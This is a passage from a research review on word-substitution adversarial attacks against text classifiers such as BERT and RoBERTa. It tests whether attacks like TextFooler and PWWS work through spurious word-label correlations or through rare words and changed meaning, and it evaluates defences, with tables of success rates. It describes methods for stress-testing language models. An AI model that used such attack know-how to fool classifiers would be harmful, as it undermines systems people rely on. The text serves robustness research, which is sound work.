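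Researchers could separate the two sources by splitting a dataset in half and training a classifier on each half. Words that correlate with a label by chance would mostly differ between the halves, so attacks that rely on them shouldn't transfer. Words that correlate with a label because of the writers' habits would be the same in both. The transfer results of Kuleshov and colleagues don't distinguish the two sources, because all four classifiers learned from the same reviews.

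### Is every correlated word spurious?

Gardner and colleagues treat any correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, replied that this doesn't go far enough. In their example training set of four phrases, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model could memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good".

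Balancing the pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but once every combination of words is balanced, a model has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfect balance is desirable. People rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model needs them too when a text leaves out information.

Serrano and colleagues found that balancing single words across labels can make word pairs less balanced. They reweighted the SNLI training examples to spread 3,866 words more evenly across the labels. The average imbalance of single words fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but that of a sample of word pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Models trained on the reweighted data were still clearly more accurate on the usual labels.

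Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that the definition covers too much. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with positive reviews, and the two correlations have the same status under Gardner and colleagues' definition. But reviewers could easily dislike pizza, whereas it is hard to imagine them using "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it.

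Eisenstein built a toy language in which every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. Only the verb phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment. Pizza and sushi are equally common subjects, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaints. A sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 75% when α = 0.5. This correlation is spurious in the usual sense because changing the subject never changes the sentiment. Collecting reviews from people with other tastes could remove it.

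"Delicious", by contrast, would be uninformative only if negation were so common that the word appeared as often in complaints, such as "wasn't delicious", as in praise. If 90% of both positive and negative sentences contain no negation, a sentence with a positive adjective is positive 90% of the time. Eisenstein argues that no reasonable definition of bias would count this correlation as bias. For every word in his language to be uninformative, half of all sentences would have to be negated, in praise and complaints alike, which is far more than in real language.

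The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews, and object to it only as a way to test whether a machine understands language. Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for explaining attacks, for the same reason that Joshi and colleagues' probability of necessity is useful. A z-test on film reviews would flag "amazing" along with the name of any actor who happens to appear in good films. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the task, such as that a review's sentiment shouldn't depend on the cast.

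The z-test can also miss words that matter. In the toy language with perfectly balanced negation, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" is correlated with the label, so the test flags neither. Yet replacing "wasn't" with "was" reverses the sentiment.

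## Objections about changed meaning and rare words, 2020 to 2022

The spurious-signal explanation assumes that an attack doesn't change the correct answer. If a replacement changes a review's meaning, the model may be right to change its answer. From 2020 on, several teams asked people to read the altered texts and found that many of the supposed synonyms changed the meaning. Others noticed that the new words were much rarer than the old ones. Models might then fail because they had few training examples of these words, regardless of which label the words go with.

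### How people rated the replacements

Morris and colleagues thought earlier studies were wrong to ask people how similar two passages were, because passages that differ by a few words look similar, and so get high ratings, even when they mean different things. They instead showed people the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each text from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one film review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

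They then used more ratings to set stricter limits. On average, people agreed that one word could replace another only when the cosine similarity of the two word vectors reached about 0.9. They report that TextFooler accepted similarities as low as 0.5. Their stricter version of the attack also requires a similarity of 0.98 between the original and altered texts, and that a grammar checker finds no new errors.

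| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler → stricter version | Attack success rate, TextFooler → stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop in the success rate. Without it, the rate went back up to between 53% and 87%. Some of the remaining successes are hard to explain by either changed meaning or rare words. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" flipped the predicted label, although the sentiment is the same and "films" can't be rare in film reviews.

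Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made a stronger claim in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They attacked BERT classifiers for Yelp reviews and for AG News, a collection of news stories in four topics. For each attack, people saw 100 replacements with a few words of context and rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

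| Attack | Average rating | Share rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every replacement was acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the share of valid attacks is about

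Σ p(i) · qⁱ.

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, and one that changes three words is valid 0.24³ = 1.4% of the time. Averaging over the actual number of words changed gives a validity rate of about 4% for TextFooler's successful attacks, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve the meaning.

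Multiplying the shares like this assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that they aren't, but think the true share of valid attacks is probably even lower, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. The true share could also be higher, because there may be good synonyms for most of the words in some texts and for hardly any in others. In the extreme case, where a text's three replacements are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, 24% of the attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%.

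Hauser and colleagues also present evidence that doesn't depend on this arithmetic. PWWS sets no minimum word similarity. When they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, PWWS's success rate fell from 65% to 16% on AG News and from 92% to 33% on Yelp. TextFooler already had this minimum, but it compared each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text could drift from its original meaning one word at a time. Comparing with the original cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

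These drops probably overstate the number of bad replacements, since a stricter limit also gives the attack fewer words to try. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some replacements that scored well below the limit of 0.9 chosen by Morris and colleagues.

### Where the bad synonyms come from

Chiang and his co-author Hung-yi Lee looked for the source of the problem in the lists of candidate words. WordNet groups synonyms by sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a fair replacement. "Urge" belongs to another sense of "recommend", but PWWS puts the synonyms of all senses in one list.

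A program worked out the sense of each original word in 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in 4,140 news stories. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in that sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

The word vectors that TextFooler uses did no better. Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one among a word's 30 nearest neighbours. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. These figures may understate how many neighbours were acceptable replacements, because a word can suit a sentence without being a listed synonym, and Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge the replacements.

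The filters meant to remove bad candidates also performed poorly. Cosine similarity separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly but was only slightly better than chance at telling the right sense of a word from a wrong one. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each news story, the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues had used reported about one error per story. Many of the stricter attack's successes use ungrammatical verb forms. These errors look odd but rarely change whether a review is positive.

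### Changed meaning, same label

For the spurious-signal explanation, what matters is whether the right label stays the same, and a replacement can alter the meaning without altering the label. Wang and colleagues separate the two requirements in their survey of robustness research. Three replacements show how they come apart:

- One hostile IMDB review called a film "one of the dullest movies" the writer had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and RoBERTa classified the review as positive. The word means something else, but the rest of the review is still scathing, and readers gave its sentiment the lowest possible score. The example comes from Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*.
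- Another attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", an example given in *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacked texts. This changed both the meaning and the right label.
- Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right label.

A low rating for preserved meaning therefore doesn't show that the model was right to change its answer. To find that out, researchers have to ask people to label the altered text.

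Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy asked 378 people about both in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), using film and service reviews of at most 50 words. Mozes and colleagues collected sentiment ratings for altered versions of 170 IMDB reviews, which are usually longer. The table shows how often people gave the original label to altered texts that a model had misclassified.

| Text | Meaning preserved (1–4), Dyrmishi and colleagues | Original label, Dyrmishi and colleagues | Original label, Mozes and colleagues |
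|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 88.8% | – |
| TextFooler | 2.47 | 85.9% | 93% |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 2.67 | 84.2% | 86% |
| Attack by Kuleshov and colleagues | 2.09 | 86.8% | – |
| PWWS | 2.09 | 74.8% | – |
| BERT-Attack | 2.07 | 71.1% | – |
| BAE | 1.70 | 55.4% | 82% |

TextFooler's changes scored badly on meaning, yet people labelled the altered reviews almost as accurately as unaltered ones. PWWS and the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues had the same meaning rating, but labelling accuracy differed by 12 points. BAE did far worse on the short texts, where accuracy was 55.4%, close to guessing. A long review usually contains enough other evidence for people to label it correctly despite a few bad replacements. The figures from Mozes and colleagues may also be somewhat high, because the study left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating.

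Two of Hauser's co-authors, Zhao Meng and Roger Wattenhofer, had reported a similar result for their own attack. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people's accuracy on altered IMDB reviews was only 2% lower than on the originals.

Word substitutions are more likely to change the correct label in tasks that compare two texts. In *AdvExpander* (2020), people judged whether two questions had the same meaning, and their accuracy fell to 71.5% on TextFooler's examples. In one example, TextFooler had replaced "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer" with "mechanised".

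The harshest result comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which applied 14 attack methods to sentiment, inference and question-matching tasks. At least four of five people agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the altered texts. This figure can't be compared directly with those in the table, because some of the methods rewrite whole sentences or add typos, and a text counted as a failure even if people merely disagreed about its label.

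The objection about meaning therefore explains many of BAE's successes and a good share of the successes on paired texts. It explains few of TextFooler's successes on film reviews, where the model usually makes a mistake. Even these mistakes needn't involve a spurious signal. "Neatest" is a word of praise, and a model that gives it more weight than the rest of the review has relied on it too much. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, the word is relevant to a positive label but not sufficient for one.

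### Replacement words are rarer

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often the words that attacks replaced and their substitutes occurred in the training data. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, the words it removed had an average log frequency of 6.9, or about 1,000 occurrences. The words it put in averaged 4.4, or about 80 occurrences. The drop was similar for the genetic attack, from about 670 occurrences to 40.

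They turned this difference into a detector. It replaces each word below a certain frequency with the most common word of similar meaning, then runs the model again. Let X be the text, X′ the version with more common words, and y the label that the model gives X. The detector flags X as an attack if

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ,

where f(X)_y is the model's confidence in label y. The team set γ so that the detector flagged no more than 10% of the ordinary texts they used for tuning.

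PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa classified as negative. After the detector restored "smart" and "sweet", RoBERTa again classified the review as positive, with 99.9% confidence. On IMDB, the detector caught 76.4% of PWWS's successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it caught with the share of flagged texts that were attacks, was 91.4%.

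Rare words are a useful sign of an attack, but they are not necessarily the reason it worked. Replacing them with common words often restores the original text, which would undo the attack whatever caused the model to fail.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, extended the idea to word sequences. Changing "impressed" to "stunning" introduces a more common word, but the pair "be stunning" may never occur in the training data. Across six attacks, 91% of the altered texts had a lower average word frequency than the originals, and 94% had a lower average word-pair frequency. However, synonyms tend to be rarer than the words they replace, so random replacement would also produce a high percentage.

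Lu and colleagues also made random replacements in IMDB reviews, without searching for damaging ones. Replacements with rarer words reduced the model's confidence in the right label, while replacements with more common words had little effect. This is more direct evidence that rarity does some harm.

### Training on similar replacements

Hauser and colleagues tried to remove the weakness by making rare words familiar to the model. During training, they picked out the words that most influenced the model, up to 40% of each text, and replaced them with words of at least 0.5 cosine similarity, favouring the less similar ones. The model learned from both the original and altered text, with the same label for each. TextFooler's success rate fell from 90% to 30% on Yelp and from 85% to 52% on AG News.

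Hauser and colleagues take this result as confirmation that the attacks succeed by feeding the model poor data. But the result fits both explanations, because the method, like earlier retraining on altered texts, could also have weakened false links between words and labels.

A second experiment on Yelp fits poorly with the idea that familiarity is enough. When Hauser and colleagues added 179,335 reviews altered by TextFooler to the training data, TextFooler's success rate rose slightly, to 95%. On AG News, the same method lowered it from 85% to 56%. They suspect that the Yelp examples were less useful because the attack had needed to change fewer words. The Yelp model was also trained for only two passes through the data, compared with 12 for the model trained on random replacements.

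Lu and colleagues' training has the same ambiguity. They trained models on blends of synonyms, chosen either by how much they raised the model's error or by how rare the words were. On IMDB, the first way of choosing raised average accuracy under attack from 10.7% to 68.2%, and the second raised it to between 67.8% and 69.3%. Rarity is evidently a good guide to which replacements a model needs to be trained on.

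### Why rarity fits both explanations

Chance correlations are largest for rare words, as the model of Kuleshov and colleagues implies. On Yelp, the words that TextFooler removed occurred a median of 4,240 times in the training data, while the words it inserted occurred a median of 19 times. A word that occurs 18 times and has no real connection with either label has a 12% chance of being at least twice as common under the wrong label as under the right one. If all 50 of TextFooler's candidate replacements for a word were this rare, about six would show this imbalance.

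An attack looking for spurious words and one looking for words the model doesn't understand would therefore both end up with rare words. They would differ in which label the words lean towards. Hauser and colleagues measured this too, by checking whether each word was relatively most frequent in texts with the right label. The table shows their results for Yelp, where a word unconnected to the label would lean towards the right one about half the time.

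| Attack | Median occurrences, old words → new words | Share leaning towards the right label, old words → new words |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4,240 → 19 | 73% → 45% |
| PWWS | 5,715 → 13 | 75% → 34% |
| BERT-Attack | 4,521 → 3,398 | 75% → 36% |
| BAE | 4,601 → 44 | 76% → 42% |

The words that attacks insert do lean towards the wrong label, as the spurious-signal explanation predicts, but only slightly for TextFooler. On AG News, which has four topics, 25% of TextFooler's new words were most frequent in the correct topic, the share expected by chance. For PWWS the share was 16%, which fits the prediction better. Much of TextFooler's effect may come from the words it removes.

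BERT-Attack shows that attacks don't need rare words. It succeeded on 93% of the Yelp reviews with replacements nearly as common as the original words. But people judged that only 7% of its replacements preserved the meaning, which means many of the new words may be genuine evidence for the wrong label. Hauser and colleagues suggest that BERT-Attack's loose limits let it find more effective words, while stricter attacks have to rely on unfamiliar words.

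### Comparing words of equal frequency

Two simple attacks in the 2020 paper by Mozes and colleagues help separate the effect of word rarity from other causes. Both picked words at random and replaced them with WordNet synonyms, changing at most 20% of a text. One chose each synonym at random, and the other chose the one that did the most damage. The replacements were about equally rare in both attacks, with average log frequencies of 3.4 and 3.6, but RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB fell from 93.4% to 87.3% under the random attack and to 41.5% under the other.

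Rarity alone therefore lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only about six points, and most of the damage depended on *which* rare word the attack chose. Rarity mattered more for an older recurrent network, whose accuracy fell from 83.1% to 64.7% with random synonyms. The experiment doesn't show why some rare words were so harmful. They may have been associated with the wrong label, but they may also have changed the meaning or triggered a quirk of the model.

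Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, compared successful and failed attacks on the same classifier, using only texts that had kept their sentiment for human readers. For the genetic attack, the average drop in log frequency was 1.4 in successes and 1.5 in failures. For BAE, it was 1.9 in successes and 2.0 in failures. If rarity decided the outcome, the successes should have had the larger drop. However, the replacements in a failed attack aren't necessarily harmless, because the attack chose them for lowering the right label's score, even if they didn't lower it enough to change the prediction.

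They also analysed attacks written by people, who changed individual words in film reviews while watching the classifier's response. Successful attacks lowered the log frequency by only 0.5, so the new words were a little over half as common as the old ones. A classifier can evidently fail even when the new words are familiar and the review is still clearly positive or negative. People replaced sentiment words more often than most of the automated attacks did, so these failures may again come from the classifier relying too much on relevant words.

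None of these studies made the comparison that would separate the two explanations. Researchers would need to try many replacements at the same position in a text, all about equally frequent in the training data, and compare those that change the model's prediction with those that don't. If spurious signals are the cause, the replacements that change the prediction should appear with the wrong label in the training data more often than the others do, whereas if unfamiliarity is the cause, both groups should appear with it about equally often. People would first have to check that the original label is still correct after each replacement, and the researchers would have to leave out words like "neatest" that express a sentiment themselves.

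Training one model on each half of a dataset could distinguish chance correlations from habitual ones, and it would also strengthen this test. Some rare words would be equally frequent in both halves but appear more often with the label "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. If the models relied on spurious signals, such a word would push their predictions in opposite directions, even though its meaning and frequency were the same in both halves.

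In preliminary experiments for their 2020 paper, Mozes and colleagues barred attacks from using rarer words, and the attacks became much less effective. This doesn't show that rarity was the cause, because the restriction also left the attacks with fewer words to choose from. A fair test would need a second attack with an equally short list of candidates, chosen without regard to frequency.

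## Removing spurious signals to see whether attacks weaken, 2021 to 2026

Researchers can also change the model instead of the attack. If spurious signals cause the failures, a model that no longer relies on them should be harder to attack (the fourth prediction). To test this, researchers have to show that a model has stopped using the signals and then run a new attack on it. In most published work, they do only one of these, because they aim to build a better model rather than explain the attacks.

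### Balancing the words in the data

The most direct approach is to remove the correlations from the training data. Serrano and colleagues did this by giving each training example a weight, so that some examples count for more than others. They looked for weights q that satisfy

q(label | word) = 1/K

for every label and every word that occurs at least 100 times. Here q(label | word) is the share of the word's total weight that falls on examples with that label, and K is the number of labels. No set of weights balances thousands of words perfectly, so they minimised the sum of the squared gaps.

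The weights can become extreme. In SNLI, the word "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs. To balance this word alone, those 13 pairs would need two thirds of the total weight of pairs containing it, so each would have to count about 360 times as much as a contradiction. A model trained this way would still see only 13 examples of "nobody" in a sentence that doesn't contradict the premise.

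On a dataset of duplicate questions, the reweighting cut the average imbalance of single words from 0.154 to 0.047, a larger improvement than on SNLI. Three RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted questions were still more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label. The probability of gaps that large arising by chance was at most one in 80,000. It had been far smaller before the reweighting, so the evidence of bias became weaker but remained strong. (These probabilities show how certain it is that some reliance remains, not how much.)

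RoBERTa's remaining reliance on the words might have come from its pretraining. To check, Serrano and colleagues trained recurrent networks from scratch on the reweighted data, and those relied on the words too. They suggest that the examples with unusual labels are too few and too similar, and that some are of poor quality. The reweighting also made word pairs less balanced, so a model could still learn the old associations from the pairs.

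Serrano and colleagues didn't attack the reweighted models. A successful attack wouldn't have counted against the spurious-signal explanation, because the models were still using the signals.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) removed particular words instead. They listed the words a BERT sentiment classifier paid most attention to, then favoured those that mattered in one dataset but not in another, such as "Spielberg", which might matter for films but not restaurants. Finally, they replaced each candidate with synonyms and kept the candidate only if the replacements changed the classifier's accuracy enough. Changing "bread" to "loaf" in one negative review of a kitchen product made the classifier label it positive.

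Human annotators then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, they judged 4% of the top 50 candidates irrelevant before the synonym step and 32% after it. On Yelp reviews, the share rose from 30% to 56%. This is some of the most direct evidence that spurious words and synonym substitution are connected, because the words whose replacement disrupted the classifier were more often irrelevant. But on SST-2, about two thirds of the words that passed the synonym step did determine the sentiment.

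Removing the irrelevant words achieved little overall. Wang and colleagues retrained the classifier on the kitchen reviews with these words hidden. The new classifier got 24% right of the test reviews that contained such words and that the original had got wrong. But its accuracy on all the test reviews containing the words stayed at 99.15%, so it must have made about as many new errors as it corrected. The figures were the same when they also hid the words in the test reviews. The classifier couldn't have relied on the words there, so the remaining errors must have had another source, and some of those reviews may have been hard or mislabelled. Wang and colleagues didn't attack the retrained classifier.

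### Training alongside a biased model

Product-of-experts training leaves the data alone and changes what the model gains from spurious signals. Researchers first train a deliberately limited model that can use little else, such as one that reads only the hypothesis. They then train the main model on the combined prediction

combined(y) ∝ p(y) · b(y),

where p(y) is the main model's probability for label y and b(y) is the limited model's.

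Suppose the limited model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each when the input contains "nobody", while the main model still gives each label one third. The combined probabilities are then the same as the limited model's. If the right label is "contradiction", the loss is only 0.11, so training on this example changes the main model little. If the right label is "neutral", the loss is 3.0, and the main model has to learn something that outweighs the clue. After training, researchers discard the limited model and use the main one alone.

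In *Less is Better*, Wu and Gui (2022) used MultiNLI pairs altered by TextFooler to test models trained this way and models trained with two related methods. In the first, the learned mixin, the main model adjusts how much it uses the limited model's prediction on each example. The second, confidence regularisation, makes the main model less confident on examples with spurious signals.

Their own method, RISK, doesn't need a limited model. It compresses BERT's internal summary of each pair into a small number of dimensions, on the assumption that this will keep features shared by all kinds of examples and remove shortcuts. In the table, HANS is a test set of inference pairs on which judging by word overlap often gives the wrong answer.

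| Model | Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | HANS | Pairs altered by TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.5% | 61.2% | 33.0% |
| Product of experts | 84.1% | 66.3% | 53.8% |
| Learned mixin | 84.2% | 64.0% | 54.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 67.1% | 48.5% |
| RISK | 84.5% | 71.3% | 57.1% |

Wu and Gui created the altered pairs by attacking BERT and then gave the same pairs to every model, so the comparison measures how well the attack transfers. The debiased models rely less on word overlap, and their accuracy on the altered pairs is 15 to 24 points higher. This appears to match the fourth prediction, but an attack usually does less damage to models it wasn't built against.

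Earlier results show how large that effect can be. In BERT-Attack's transfer tests, models without any debiasing correctly classified 43% to 60% of altered MultiNLI pairs when the attack had targeted a different model. All four debiased models in the table score within that range. The attacks differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that debiasing had no effect, but the gain could come entirely from the choice of target.

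Wu and Gui's results on Adversarial NLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to fool models, support the same conclusion. In the first round, BERT scored 0% and the debiased models scored 22% to 25%. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, so BERT's 0% suggests that the pairs were included because BERT had failed on them. In the second and third rounds, BERT scored about 29% and the debiased models scored 27% to 32%.

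A fair comparison would also test a second BERT, trained normally from a different random starting point, on the same altered pairs. Running TextFooler against each model separately would be even better. If debiasing removes the weakness, these new attacks should also fail more often against the debiased model.

A further problem with RISK is that Wu and Gui define the features it should remove to include ones that are relevant to the task but non-robust. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar difficulty in *DBR*. Their method hides the words that most influence a model and trains the model to give much the same prediction without them. Because this could hide "excellent" in a favourable film review, they hide words less often in examples that seem to contain fewer shortcuts. The method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6%, but they tested it on unusual datasets, not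 under attack.

### Limiting what a classifier can keep

Zhang and colleagues did run new attacks on their models. They wanted to remove non-robust features like those that Ilyas and colleagues had described in images. They put an extra layer between BERT and the classifier that passes on a short, noisy summary T of the text X. The ideal training loss is

L = −I(Y; T) + β · I(X; T),

where I is mutual information, the average amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards a summary that predicts the label Y, and the second penalises one that contains a lot of detail about the text. Neither quantity is easy to compute. In practice, Zhang and colleagues minimised the ordinary classification error plus β times a measure of how far each text's summary departs from a single bell-shaped distribution.

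The next table shows accuracy under TextFooler when the attack could change at most 15% of the words. Adversarial training here means repeatedly shifting the word vectors in the direction that most increases the model's error, then training the model to give the right answer anyway. This method doesn't identify any features, spurious or not.

| Training | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
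| Ordinary BERT | 25.3% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 27.9% | 59.0% | 35.7% |
| Information bottleneck | 37.6% | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| Bottleneck with another form of adversarial training | 40.4% | 70.8% | 64.3% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed. Accuracy under attack, however, depends on how many words the attack may change. With no limit, the bottleneck model's accuracy on SST-2 was 21.1%, compared with 5.6% for ordinary BERT.

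These are large improvements under new attacks, but the loss does not distinguish spurious signals from legitimate ones. A spurious word predicts the label in the training data, so the first term rewards the summary for including it. Whether the summary keeps a word depends on how strongly the word predicts the label, and a simplified calculation gives the threshold.

In the earlier example, "definitely" appears in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, and "certainly" appears in the rest. Recording which word a review contains takes one bit. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the penalty for this bit is 0.1. Knowing the word provides only 0.03 bits of information about the label, which is less than the penalty, so the summary should omit it. If the split were 95% to 5%, knowing the word would provide 0.71 bits, and the summary should include it.

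A bottleneck should therefore remove weak signals and keep strong ones, whether or not they are relevant to the task, so it would probably keep "nobody" in SNLI. Its success fits the idea that synonym attacks add up many weak, accidental associations. It fits the rival explanation just as well, because a bottleneck should also discard the identity of a rare synonym, which takes more information to record than it provides about the label.

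Attacks on spelling make the spurious-signal explanation look less necessary. Zhang and colleagues also used DeepWordBug, which swaps, deletes and inserts letters. The bottleneck raised accuracy under this attack from 25.3% to 70.0% on AG News and from 24.3% to 64.3% on IMDB. Misspelt words rarely appear in the training data, so they can hardly have misleading associations with labels. But the attack also hides the original word, and the bottleneck may have made the model less dependent on any single word.

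Zhang and colleagues checked which words their bottleneck model uses. They deleted each word from attacked SST-2 sentences, measured how far the probability of the correct label fell, and rescaled the results so that their absolute values summed to 100% for each sentence. They added up the scores of the words whose sentiment matched the sentence. The total was −7.9% for ordinary BERT and 4.6% for the bottleneck model. In one example, words such as "perhaps" and "the" strongly influenced BERT, while the bottleneck model relied more on "joyless".

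This is the right kind of evidence, but the comparison partly measures accuracy. Ordinary BERT classified 2.7% of these sentences correctly, compared with 37.1% for the bottleneck model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score rises with accuracy. Testing the two models on unaltered sentences that both classify correctly would avoid the problem.

### Averaging over a hidden cause

Zhao and colleagues built their defence on the spurious-signal explanation more explicitly than any other team. In their account, a hidden factor N influences both the text X and its label Y. In their example, N is whether the reviewer is a professional or an amateur, which affects both the jargon in the review and its label. An ordinary classifier uses the jargon to infer the type of reviewer, and from that the likely label.

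Their remedy comes from the theory of causation:

p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn.

The expression do(x) means that someone sets the text from outside, as an attacker does, instead of a reviewer writing it naturally. The formula averages over all values n of the hidden factor, weighting each by its overall probability p(n), whereas an ordinary prediction weights each by p(n | x), its probability given the text.

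Suppose half of all reviewers are professionals, and a favourable review has a 90% chance of a positive label if an amateur wrote it and a 70% chance if a professional did. Without jargon, the review is 95% likely to be by an amateur, so the ordinary prediction is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89% positive. An attacker adds jargon, which makes a professional author 95% likely, and the prediction falls to 71%. The adjusted prediction is 80% in both cases because it ignores what the jargon suggests about the author.

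Zhao and colleagues don't measure jargon, though, or find out who wrote any review. They assume that N is random noise, convert the text into a list of numbers s(x), add the noise and average the classifier's output. An existing theorem guarantees that the answer will stay the same as long as the attacker moves s(x) by less than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where σ is the size of the noise, p_A and p_B are the averaged scores of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 1.28.

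The second half of the method keeps the attacker within this distance. For each training text, Zhao and colleagues compute an upper limit R̂ on how far any combination of allowed substitutions could move s(x). They then minimise

classification error + γ · max(0, R̂ − R + m),

where m is a safety margin and γ sets the importance of the second term. This term pulls texts that differ only by allowed synonyms closer together.

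On IMDB, the method certified 76.5% of test reviews, meaning that the classifier labels them correctly and no combination of substitutions from the list can change the label. Each certificate holds with at least 99.9% confidence. Under an actual attack, accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 5.7% for ordinary BERT.

A guarantee against every listed substitution is a strong result, but it doesn't support the jargon explanation. The training uses the attacker's list of synonyms, so it would help whether the model had failed because of spurious associations or because it was unfamiliar with the new words. The earlier method of Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues also trains on the list, without a theory of hidden causes, and it certified 68.6% of the reviews.

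Zhao and colleagues' tests of their method suggest that certified accuracy depends more on γ than on the size of the noise. When they lowered γ from 4 to 0.25, certified accuracy on IMDB fell from 75.3% to 48.1%. Changing the size of the noise from 0.5 to 4 altered certified accuracy on Yelp by only about 0.3 points. These results show that the noise, which stands in for the hidden cause, isn't enough on its own. It may still be necessary, because the encoder can rescale its output to suit the size of the noise.

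They also combined word substitutions with changes to sentence structure that the model hadn't seen in training. On IMDB, accuracy fell only to 74.4%, which they attribute to removing other hidden causes. But the older method's accuracy fell just as little, from 68.6% to 67.7%. On Yelp, both methods lost about 10 points.

### Editing a known signal

A method from October 2026 uses a similar average but applies it to a signal that researchers can name. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the trained model unchanged and alter its inputs. If a signal has several possible values s, such as a person's gender, an editor writes one version of the text for each value. The final prediction is

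f(x) = Σ w_s · M(τ(x, s)),

where τ(x, s) is the version with value s, M is the model's prediction and the weights w_s add up to 1. The original value no longer affects the answer, provided that the editor changes nothing else and the weights don't depend on it.

They used six open language models with 1.5 billion to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the signal was an opinion at the end of the text, such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, they decided whether a biography belonged to an attorney or a paralegal, and the signal was gender. The models were fine-tuned on data in which one value of the signal appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The association was then reversed in the test data.

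The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one label above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and values below 0.5 mean that the signal is misleading the model.

| Prediction | Maths, fine-tuned | Occupation, fine-tuned | Maths, no fine-tuning | Occupation, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
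| Weighted average over edits | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Model trained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | – | – |

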